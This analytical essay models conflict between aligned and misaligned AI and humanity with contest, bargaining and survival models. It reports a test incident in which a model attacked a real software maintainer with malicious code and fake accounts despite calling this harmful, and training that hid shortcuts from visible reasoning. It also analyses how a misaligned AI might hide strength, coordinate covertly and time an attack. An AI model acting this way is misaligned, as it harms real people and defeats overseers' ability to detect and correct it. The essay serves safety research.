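A contest success function produces one probability, and most models assume that both sides know it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks this assumption is especially unlikely to hold between AI and humanity. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he uses the bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys a fraction d of what the sides are fighting over. If side 1's chance of winning is p, it can expect p × (1 − d) from a war, and side 2 can expect (1 − p) × (1 − d).

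If a war would destroy 20% of the prize in the reference case, the aligned side can expect 72% of the prize from fighting and the misaligned side 8%. That leaves 20% to bargain over. Any deal that gives the misaligned side between 8% and 28% is better for both sides than a war.

This room for a deal exists only if the two sides roughly agree about the odds. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the room disappears once the sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. Concealment could easily push them past that point. Suppose the misaligned side has prepared a surprise that gives it a 50% chance of winning, while people still put their own chance at 90%. The misaligned side will want at least 40% of the prize, and people will want at least 72%. To convince people that its chance really is 50%, the misaligned side would have to reveal the surprise, and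 they would then prepare for it.

Goldstein gives several reasons why AI strength is hard to estimate. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict. The fighting might be over information and control of the internet, with few past conflicts to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI system. In training, AI systems learn strategies that their designers did not write and have trouble interpreting, and they can behave unpredictably in new situations. They also make decisions much faster than people, and it is hard to say how much that would matter.

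Difficulty alone doesn't produce disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure and arrive at the same estimate. Goldstein answers that people and AI systems may analyse evidence in very different ways, and that people who assume AI systems will always be obedient may put their own chance of winning at 100%. Each side also has a reason to bluff about its strength, and a bluff is harder to expose when nobody has a good estimate to begin with. (He adds a separate argument that shifting power would make promises hard to keep.)

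The argument is persuasive about how wide the uncertainty is, but less persuasive about which way people will err. They may be overconfident, but they could also overestimate a system they don't understand and offer it more than its strength would justify. Unlike generals, they can test copies of a system thousands of times before any conflict starts. How much this helps depends on whether the system behaves in a conflict as it did in the tests.

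### How far tests can reveal what a system will do

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether AI systems could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the systems took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs involved its model Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs overall. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards.

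In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), but it raised the question of whether anyone could have predicted it by asking the model what it thought of such an attack.

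Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to find out. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on with its task. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

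Most of the other models the researchers tested also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. A modeller who estimated Mythos 5's conduct from its answers would have been badly wrong.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of its runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. The lower rates could reflect a real improvement, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were taking an alignment test, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

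The models also held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Such restraint could disappear once an attack became easier, much as Axelrod's threshold rule would suggest. However, nothing indicates that Mythos 5 was saving anything for later.

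The researchers think that Mythos 5 was probably trying to finish its assigned task, and that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, such as the false claim that the maintainer was simulated. They caution that such motives are hard to establish, and that their findings come only from cybersecurity tasks. The incident is not evidence of planned conflict with people, but the biased reasoning is still a problem for anyone trying to spot hostility early, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

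Tests can also make a system look more hostile than it is. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions because it treated the test as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. Recognising a test sometimes made Gemini behave worse, though people often assume it makes models behave better.

Tests that find no sabotage are also hard to interpret. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* found no sabotage by three Claude models, but noted that its tests could miss a capable model that acted only when it was confident of success. In later tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage attempts 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. It again urged caution because models increasingly recognise tests.

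Training can make the visible signs less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the training look much more effective than it was.

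This was one training run, and the shortcuts were ways of getting through a task, with no opponent to deceive. The model may have learned to write less about whatever drew a penalty, without intending to hide it. But the result is a problem for the searches in the earlier example. If training people's systems to look safe also lowered the monthly chance of discovery from 5% to 1%, a year without a discovery would be much less reassuring, and people might not know that the chance had fallen.

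### What hiding costs the hidden side

So far concealment has looked like a free advantage, but it can be expensive. A system that is trying to pass as aligned has to spend most of its time doing what people ask. It can't openly rehearse an attack, build the tools it needs or move to better machines. If only a fraction h of its ten units is of any use when the attack begins, the aligned side's chance of winning becomes

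p1 = 90f / (90f + 10h)

When f and h are both a third, 30 units face 3.3 and the chance is back to 90%. In the ratio form, surprise therefore helps the misaligned side only if it loses a smaller fraction of its strength by staying hidden than the defenders lose by starting late. Systems that people have wrongly counted as aligned lose less by hiding, because people will supply them with electricity, repairs and perhaps better hardware.

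A misaligned side that hides also finds it harder to grow, because it can't easily buy chips or raise money, while the aligned side can do both. If the aligned side doubled its compute to 180 units while the misaligned side stayed at ten, a third of the aligned side's compute, or 60 units, would arrive in time, and its chance of winning would rise from 75% to 86%.

Coordination also risks exposure. If ten systems share a plan and each has a 1% chance per month of revealing it, people have a 70% chance of learning about it within a year. The systems could lower that risk by communicating less, but that would make a joint attack harder. Copies of one model might avoid this tradeoff, since they can act alike without communicating. A modeller who assumes that a large conspiracy would leak should therefore say whether it consists of different systems or of copies.

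A failed attempt can also expose the side that made it. In the July incident, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and it contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The organisation has since tightened its security and monitoring, and it no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. An attacker who had hoped to use the same route again would have lost it. (Mythos 5 was not trying to stay hidden for months, so the quick response is only modest evidence about how soon people would catch a system that was.)

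The risk of exposure could deter a misaligned AI even if it had a surprise ready. In the earlier example based on Saklakov's model, an AI that would lose everything in a failed attack should attack only if its chance of success is above about 51%. If only a third of the defenders' compute arrived in time, the AI's chance would rise from 10% to 25%, which isn't enough. It would need to expect less than about 11% to arrive in time. But if the chance of shutdown rose from 1% to 5% per step, cooperation would be worth much less to the AI, and a 17% chance of success would be enough. It would then attack if it expected only a third of the compute to arrive in time.

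## Letting technology and growth change during the contest

Both sides can change while a misaligned side hides and waits, or while a conflict drags on. A static model holds fixed each side's resources, the effectiveness of each unit and the formula itself, although all three could change within months.

The two sides may grow at different rates. One side may learn to get more out of each unit of compute. A new form of attack or defence may also appear, so that the old formula no longer describes the contest. A modeller needs to treat these changes separately, because it is easy to allow for one and miss another, or to count the same one twice.

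### When one side grows faster

Suppose that the reference case holds today, that the misaligned side's strength doubles every 4 months, and that the aligned side's doubles every 12. After t months the ratio between them is

F1/F2 = 9 × 2^(t/12) / 2^(t/4) = 9 × 2^(−t/6)

The aligned side's advantage therefore halves every six months. With m = 1, its chance of winning falls from 90% to 82% after 6 months and 69% after 12. The sides are level after about 19 months, when 2^(t/6) reaches 9.

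| Months | Aligned against misaligned strength | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k ≈ 0.0275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 against 10 | 90% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 6 | 127 against 28 | 82% | 95% | 94% |
| 12 | 180 against 80 | 69% | 84% | 94% |
| 15 | 214 against 135 | 61% | 72% | 90% |
| 24 | 360 against 640 | 36% | 24% | under 0.1% |

The exponent m doesn't affect when the sides draw level, but a higher m makes the fall steeper around that date. Under the difference form, the aligned side's odds improve at first. For about nine months, the larger side adds more units than the smaller one despite growing more slowly, so the gap widens. The odds return to their starting level at 15 months, and nine months later the aligned side has almost no chance. Someone who checked these odds every quarter would see no cause for alarm for over a year.

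If we swap the growth rates, delay helps the aligned side just as much, raising its chance to 95% after 6 months and 97% after 12. So whether delay helps the aligned side depends on relative growth, not on who is ahead today. A misaligned side in hiding can't easily buy chips, but it might grow quickly by copying itself onto poorly guarded machines, at least until it ran out of easy targets. If it outgrew the aligned side for six months and only matched it afterwards, the aligned side's chance would settle at 82%.

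The growth rates in this example apply to strength, so a modeller who tracks only compute could miss the shift entirely. Suppose both sides' compute doubles every 12 months, so the aligned side always has 90% of the total, while the misaligned side's effectiveness doubles every 6 months. After t months, the misaligned side's strength has grown by a factor of 2^(t/12) × 2^(t/6) = 2^(t/4), and every number in the table stays the same. A modeller who has measured growth in strength should not also raise the effectiveness multiplier e, because that would count the growth in effectiveness twice.

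Effectiveness can also jump. If the misaligned side found a method that tripled what it got from each unit, the aligned side's chance would immediately drop from 90% to 75%. If the original growth rates then continued, the sides would be level after 9.5 months instead of 19.

### How fast AI has been improving

The doubling times of 4 and 12 months are illustrations, but 4 months is close to one real trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

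This trend describes the best models at each date, whoever uses them, so it doesn't directly measure the balance between two sides. If both sides always had equally good models, the odds in the ratio form would not change. The trend matters when one side's models are behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, year-old models have about a tenth of the current time horizon. If a unit's fighting strength were proportional to its time horizon, a lead of about 11 months would offset an opponent's ninefold advantage in compute.

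However, there is little reason to think fighting strength is proportional to time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks also have no opponent trying to make the model fail.

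The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that kind is tolerable in a model that depends on relative growth, but not in one that depends on what a system can do on a given date.

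Performance on tidy tasks may also overstate progress in real work, and a conflict would be messier than either. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

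Growth rates can change too. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

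A speed-up shared by both sides still changes the odds if one side was already growing faster. Suppose that after six months in the first example, both sides begin to grow twice as fast. The remaining 13 months before they draw level shrink to 6.5, so the aligned side loses its lead after 12.5 months instead of 19. People would have less time to respond.

### When being first matters more than being bigger

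In the models so far, the sides grow but still fight a single contest on a chosen date. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (the philosopher who argued that people and AI would disagree about their odds) ask whether one powerful AI system will eliminate all its rivals or several will survive. They model something closer to a race, in which an attack succeeds if it comes before the defence is ready.

In their lag-attack-defence model, the first system starts preparing an attack as soon as it can act on its own. A second system reaches the same stage later, after a lag, and starts preparing a defence. The attack permanently disables the second system unless the defence is ready, so the first system wins if

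attack time < lag + defence time

Both systems take equally long to develop before they can act, so that period cancels out. In effect, this is a contest success function whose inputs are three lengths of time and whose output is either 0 or 1.

In practice nobody knows the three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as uncertain. In one of their cases, the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the lag 15 and the defence 3. The lag and the defence together average 18, so with the spread they assume around each average, the first system wins only about 0.3% of the time. Changing only the average lag, from 15 to 27, makes the first system win half the time.

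The model favours attack, as the paper points out. If attack and defence take equally long, the first system always wins, however short the lag. For the second system to survive, its defence must take less time than the first system's attack, by more than the lag.

This model doesn't use the reference case's 90 and 10, but we can bring them in by letting compute set the times. Say the first system is misaligned, has 10 units of compute and needs 30 days to prepare its attack, while the aligned side has 90 units and needs 3 days for its defence after a 15-day lag. These are the same averages as before, so the attacker wins 0.3% of the time. Now suppose the attacker has 20 units and its preparation takes half as long. If the spreads stay the same, its chance of winning rises to about 75%. In the ratio form with m = 1, the same doubling would raise its chance only from 10% to 18%. A race to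 be ready first has a threshold, so a side can look safe until its opponent nears that threshold.

A fixed outcome of 0 or 1 is crude, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest joining their model to an ordinary contest success function. Each side's capability would grow over time, and an attack's chance of success would depend on the ratio or the difference between the two capabilities at the time of the attack. The effect of a lead measured in months would then depend on how fast capabilities grow, so the modeller has to specify the growth rate. Suppose both sides follow the same growth path and the second is a year behind. If strength doubles every 12 months, the first side is always twice as strong and has a 67% chance of winning with m = 1. If strength doubles every 4 months, it is always eight times as strong and its chance is 89%.

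The bias towards attack also weakens somewhat in their later versions. A system that isn't sure whether it is first has more reason to defend, because it would lose everything if a rival struck before its defence was ready. Attacking also becomes less attractive with more rivals, because an attacker that wants sole control has to beat all of them in time. This is one reason to divide the aligned side among several independent systems, although independent groups may also commit less to the common defence.

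Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model fits a conflict between AI and people. Humans have no obvious equivalent of the lag, and the idea that one attack or one defence could settle everything comes from cybersecurity. Taking power from humanity would probably look more like a conventional war, for which they recommend existing models from the economics of conflict. Their model is more useful for the part of a conflict in which aligned and misaligned AI systems attack each other's computers.

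### When more effort helps attackers first and defenders later

Cybersecurity also shows how growth can change the odds even when both sides grow at the same rate. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that in many kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker up to some point and the defender after that.

Their cyberattack model starts with N undiscovered flaws in the defender's software. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. If the attacker puts in A units and the defender D units, the expected number of usable flaws is

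A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has found all N. We can apply this to the reference case by setting N at 100 and keeping the defender's effort at nine times the attacker's.

| Defender's effort against attacker's | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 against 1 | 0.9 | 91% |
| 45 against 5 | 2.8 | 98% |
| 90 against 10 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 99 against 11 | 0.1 | 11% |
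| 108 against 12 | 0 | 0% |

At first, extra effort mostly helps the attacker find gaps that the defender has missed. Once the defender has closed every gap, extra effort gives the attacker nothing.

Neither standard formula can reproduce this rise and fall. When both sides grow at a fixed ratio, the odds never change under the ratio form and always move towards the larger side under the difference form. The third row also gives reason to doubt the 90% in the reference case, because a defender with 90 units against 10 would lose two times out of three if one unpatched flaw were enough to win.

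Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass its troops at a weakly held point when armies are small, but when they are large the defender can hold the whole border in strength. They think France might have defended itself noticeably better against the German invasion of 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because France could then have extended the Maginot Line fortifications along the gap the Germans used.

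The defender's advantage depends on being able to cover everything, which is sometimes impossible. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the counterexample of a warship defending itself against missiles. If the ship fires nine interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 30% chance of hitting it, about 4% of missiles get through. That is an average of 0.4 missiles out of 10, but 4 out of 100. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker because the interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough of them to block every missile.

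The cyberattack model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. If new flaws kept appearing as fast as defenders removed old ones, software might be more like the missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders gain the long-run advantage only if their tools can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. They add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws as one another, which would help defenders by leaving attackers with fewer flaws that defenders have missed.

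For the same reason, a count of the flaws that AI has discovered can't show whether AI has so far helped attackers or defenders more. The useful figure would be the number of unfixed flaws that attackers know about, which they have every reason to keep secret.

### When a discovery changes the contest

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that a defender who finds a flaw has dealt with it. A recent case in cryptography shows how long it can take to fix a flaw after finding it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public. A newer family of encryption standards, designed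 to resist quantum computers, uses different mathematics and does not have these weaknesses.

The US government's assessments were harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be right if an attack were possible in principle but nobody hostile yet knew how to carry it out.

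Findings like these could change the difficulty of attack and defence in a way that m and e describe badly. Compute is almost useless against sound encryption, so an attacker with 1,000 units is hardly better off than one with 10. A mathematical shortcut can make even a small amount of compute useful, until the defenders switch to encryption without the weakness. So the contest may follow one formula before the discovery, another while defenders are switching, and a third afterwards.

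The outcome then depends on whether the defenders finish before an attacker makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but have brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. Suppose the misaligned side has a 5% chance each month of finding the weakness by itself. Its chance of finding it is 30% over the roughly seven months to the end of June, and 84% over three years. If finding the weakness gives the misaligned side a 50% chance of winning, and the reference case applies otherwise, the aligned side's chance of winning is 78% with the faster switch and 56% with the slower one. These odds are invented, but they show that speeding up a repair can help the aligned side more than a large amount of compute.

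The companies have also restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, which may delay others. They acknowledge that labs outside the US are also doing this research. The rest of the internet may take much longer to switch than two wealthy AI companies.

In this case the defenders seem to have made the discovery first, which is encouraging. But this is weak evidence that AI generally favours defenders, because an attacker who had made the discovery first would not have announced it. The researchers also used unreleased AI models. Nothing suggests that those models held anything back, but a misaligned system that made such a discovery while working for people could hide it from them. The attacker would then have a head start, and the defenders might not know there was anything to repair.

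### Why a side that expects to weaken may fight early

Changes in strength can also cause a war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents may fight even when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is that each side has private information and a motive to bluff, as in Goldstein's argument about AI and people. The other is the commitment problem, in which a side can't bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later want to break. This problem can lead to war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning.

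With the growth rates from the first example, and a war that would again destroy a fifth of the prize, fighting today is worth 72% of the prize to the aligned side (a 90% chance of the remaining four-fifths). If it waits a year, its chance of winning will fall to 69%, and fighting will be worth only 55%. If the two sides then avoided war and split the saved fifth equally, the aligned side would get 65%. This is less than 72%, so it does better to fight now.

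Better deals exist, such as a permanent split that gives 80% of the prize to the aligned side and 20% to the misaligned side, which can expect only 8% from fighting today. But in a year the misaligned side would be strong enough to demand more, and the aligned side has no way to hold it to the original terms.

Whether this leads to war depends on how fast the balance shifts and who has more bargaining power later. If the sides bargained in six months instead of a year, the aligned side could expect 75% by waiting and would have no reason to fight now. It would also have no reason to fight if bargaining came after a full year but it could claim all of the saved fifth instead of half.

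The danger also exists when the growth rates are reversed. The misaligned side's chance of winning is then 10% today and 2.7% in a year. Fighting today is worth 8% of the prize to it, because fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. If people would offer it only what it could win by force in a year, about 2%, it should attack now despite the poor odds. If it could rely on them to split equally the fifth saved by not fighting, it would get 12% and should wait. In a one-shot model, the aligned side's growth can only help that side, because it improves the odds in the next contest. The model leaves out the possibility that the misaligned side will attack early because it expects its odds to get worse.

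Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AI systems to face this problem with each other. A weaker system has little reason to make concessions to a stronger one that can accept them and attack anyway. They make an exception for systems designed with a basic drive to keep their promises.

In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) note that most formal models of war are static and treat the decision to fight as the end of the game. They credit Robert Powell, among others, with models in which a side goes to war to block a shift in power that peace would allow. In their own two-period model, the fighting itself shifts power. A war may be indecisive, but its winner gains a stronger military and a larger share of resources in peacetime. A fight whose immediate losses outweigh its immediate gains may therefore be worth starting for the advantage it gives in the next fight. A misaligned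 side might, for instance, accept heavy losses to capture a chip factory.

In the single-period version of their model, a side has a reason to attack only if it gets less in peace than it could expect to win by fighting. If the cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to the full value of what the sides are dividing, the probability of war equals that shortfall as a share of that value. A misaligned side that has a 10% chance of winning and gets nothing in peace would start a war 10% of the time. With the growth rates from the first example, this would rise to 31% after a year. People could remove the reason to attack by giving the misaligned side a share equal to its chance of winning, but that share would have to grow from 10% to 31% in the first year and to 64% by the end of the second.

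## Deciding what is at stake and what cannot be undone

Offering the misaligned side 10% of the prize because it has a 10% chance of winning assumes that a guaranteed 10% is worth as much as a 10% chance of all of it. That is true only if value rises in proportion to the share, which is doubtful for people. The first tenth of the world's resources might keep everyone alive and comfortable, while the last tenth would add little.

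### When a certain share beats a chance of everything

Suppose a side that ends up with a fraction x of the prize values it at

1 − e^(−10x)

This value rises steeply at first and levels off just below 1.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of everything | 0.10 |
| Certain 10% share | 0.63 |
| 90% chance of everything | 0.90 |
| Certain 23% share | 0.90 |
| Certain 90% share | 0.9999 |

People with these values would give up a 90% chance of winning everything for any certain share above 23%. That leaves plenty of room for a deal, even if a war would destroy nothing, but it also weakens people's bargaining position. Suppose the misaligned side values the prize in proportion to its share, so that it wants at least 10%. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction, is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here it gives people 41% and the misaligned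 side 59%, although people would have a 90% chance of winning a war. People lose little by their own values, since 41% is worth 0.98 to them, but anyone who read "90%" as a forecast of people's share would be far off.

Value can also rise more than proportionally with resources. If a misaligned AI had a goal that it could achieve only with most of the world's resources, it would prefer a 10% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed 10% share, which would be worthless to it. No small offer would then persuade it to avoid conflict.

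### How fighting shrinks the prize

In the earlier bargaining examples, a war destroyed a fifth of the prize however hard the two sides fought. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, let the damage grow with the resources each side puts into arms. In their model, two equal sides jointly produce a prize, then either fight over it or divide it according to how a fight would have gone.

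Chang and Luo found that each side arms more heavily when it expects to settle than when it expects to fight. In a war, a side's own weapons destroy some of what it hopes to win, which gives it a reason to arm less. That reason disappears in a settlement because nobody uses the weapons, but each side still needs them to back up its claim. Fighting is better for both sides if the output they lose to this extra arming exceeds the damage a war would do.

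For example, each side could have 50 units, with m set at 1 and damage rising with the fourth power of total arms, so that total arms of 40 units destroy 4 units of the prize and 80 would destroy 64.

| What both sides expect | Total units in arms | Output | Destroyed | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To fight | 40 | 60 | 4 | 28.0 |
| To settle | 46.4 | 53.6 | 0 | 26.8 |

Here both sides do better by fighting. If the weapons were 20 times as destructive, both sides would arm less, and each would get more by settling (33.7 units) than by fighting (32.8). This fits Chang and Luo's finding that more destructive weapons make fighting less likely, which they connect to nuclear deterrence.

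The case for fighting depends on the assumptions about damage, however. If damage rose only in proportion to arming, settling would always be better in this example. Chang and Luo also cite an earlier one-period model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in which war destroys a fixed proportion of the prize and settling is always better. Both sides would get far more, 50 units each, if they could agree not to arm at all.

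The link between effort and damage carries over to AI conflict. A fight is likely to be most destructive when both sides commit everything, so a modeller who assumes full commitment to get the 90% should not also assume that the prize will be undamaged.

### Why winning is not the same as surviving

No settlement can give people 90% of their survival. Nor does an aligned victory guarantee it, because a war could kill everyone before the aligned side won. If a is the chance that people survive an aligned victory, and b is the chance that they survive a misaligned one, their overall chance of survival is

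p1 × a + (1 − p1) × b

People's chance of survival is a if the aligned side wins and b if the misaligned side wins. The reference case gives them a 90% chance of survival if a is 1 and b is 0. If a is 0.9 and b is still 0, the chance falls to 81%. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, it is 86%. Each percentage point that the aligned side adds to its chance of winning raises people's chance of survival by only a − b points.

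Fighting harder could even lower people's chance of survival. In the standard model of production and fighting, the aligned side commits 21.6 units and wins 68% of the time. Committing all 90 units would raise its chance of winning to 90%. Suppose people would survive 95% of victories in the smaller war and 70% in the larger one, and would never survive a defeat. Their chance of survival would then be 65% in the smaller war and 63% in the larger.

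### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

People could also lose a great deal without any war, as Aydin Mohseni argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. The paper models people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. People value a share x at 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive the resources are when people hold them. If AI has raised s to 10, this is the same function as before.

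Mohseni's argument depends on separating two benchmarks. The baseline is people's position before AI, when they had all the resources but s was only 1. That position was worth 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. The disagreement point is what people would have if bargaining with the AI failed. Bargaining guarantees them only this much, which can be well below the baseline because the AI might fight them or outbid them for land, energy and materials.

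Suppose failed bargaining would leave people with half of their baseline, or 0.32. Suppose also that the AI relies on human labour and institutions, which need 5% of the resources to keep going. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only that 5%. They would accept, because the 5% is worth 0.39 to them. Nobody fights, and no other split would be better for both parties, yet people are much worse off than they were before AI.

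People need 10% of the resources to get back to their baseline. An AI that cares nothing for them will give up that much only if their help is worth more than that to it. If it could produce over 90% of its full output without them, no split would leave both parties better off than they would be on their own.

People have a second source of leverage if they can hurt the AI, and a contest model is relevant to this one. If the AI no longer needs their help, it will accept a deal that keeps them above their baseline only if, without the deal, they could destroy more than 10% of what it can produce. Reaching that threshold gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Damage equal to 20% of its output today would equal 2% if its output grew tenfold.

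A good chance of winning a war protects people in the same way. Suppose war follows if bargaining fails, and people value victory at 1 and defeat at 0. Then no bargain can leave them with less than 0.63 as long as their chance of winning is above 63%. In the earlier example of a misaligned side that grows faster, the aligned side's chance drops below 63% after about 14 months. From then on, a peaceful deal could leave people worse off than before AI, even though the aligned side would still be more likely to win for about another five months.

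Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. With an AI that cared nothing for people, the agreement left both parties above their baselines in 37% of them. That share was 99.6% where the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all low, and 4.1% where all three were high. These percentages describe the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

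Once people have no leverage, they stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. Let κ be the amount of its own goal that a fully independent AI could achieve with all the resources, and α the weight it gives to people's welfare instead of that goal. With the numbers above, α must be at least

0.1κ / (0.1κ + 0.63)

The required alignment is 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when it is 100 and 0.99 when it is 1,000. Mohseni acknowledges that the exact figures depend on how one measures the two parties' welfare, but the requirement approaches perfect alignment as κ grows.

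Mohseni's argument assumes, without deriving it, that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, gains bargaining power, becomes harder for people to hurt and can do more harm to them. The claim about near-perfect alignment also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it keeps finding valuable uses for more resources.

Mohseni cites Barnett for the opposing view that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who want only food, comfort and other consumption would take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with limited goals could easily leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this for such people, but replies that people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and that even an AI with limited goals may resist correction. Mohseni also concedes that people would keep their baseline if they lost nothing when bargaining failed.

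Much therefore depends on whether a powerful AI would compete with people for the same resources, which the model assumes but cannot test. Either way, peace can be a bad outcome, and a contest model that counts every settlement as a success leaves out that possibility.

The model also shows why "people" may be too broad a category. In one example, 5% of the population controls an input that the AI depends on, such as computing. That group stays above its baseline, even if the AI is not aligned at all, until the AI can produce 92% of its output independently. The other 95% need a well-aligned AI much sooner, partly because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

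### When the defender has to win every time

A single probability of winning also doesn't specify how many times the sides will fight. A defender who wins each independent engagement 99% of the time survives 50 of them with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that any constant risk, however small, eventually drives the chance of survival toward zero. The risk must keep falling fast enough for the chance of lasting survival to stay above zero.

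In the table, the first attack always has a 1% chance of succeeding.

| Each later attack's chance of success | Survives 10 attacks | 25 attacks | 50 attacks | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth each time | 85% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 94% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Halves each time | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If each failed attack halves the next one's chance of success, an endless series is only about as dangerous as two attacks at the original 1%. Eubanks' general formula gives a survival chance of p^(1/(1−b)), where p is the chance of surviving the first attack and b is the fraction of the risk that remains after each failed attack.

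Which row fits AI conflict depends on who learns more from a failed attack. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) first treats attacks as independent, so one failure doesn't change the next attack's odds. It then considers attackers who make lasting progress because each defence they break stays broken.

Whether broken defences stay broken can greatly change how many attempts an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker faces five defences and beats each one in a tenth of its attempts. If it has to beat all five in the same attempt, it will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. If broken defences stay broken, it can beat them one by one and needs only about 50 attempts on average.

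Detection can reverse this progress, because defenders who discover an attack can study their logs, reset passwords, patch software and restore whatever the attacker broke. In the example, an attacker with a 2% chance of detection per attempt gets through all five defences unnoticed 40% of the time. With a 10% chance of detection, that falls to 2.4%. Even then, if 30 attackers tried independently, at least one would get through about half the time.

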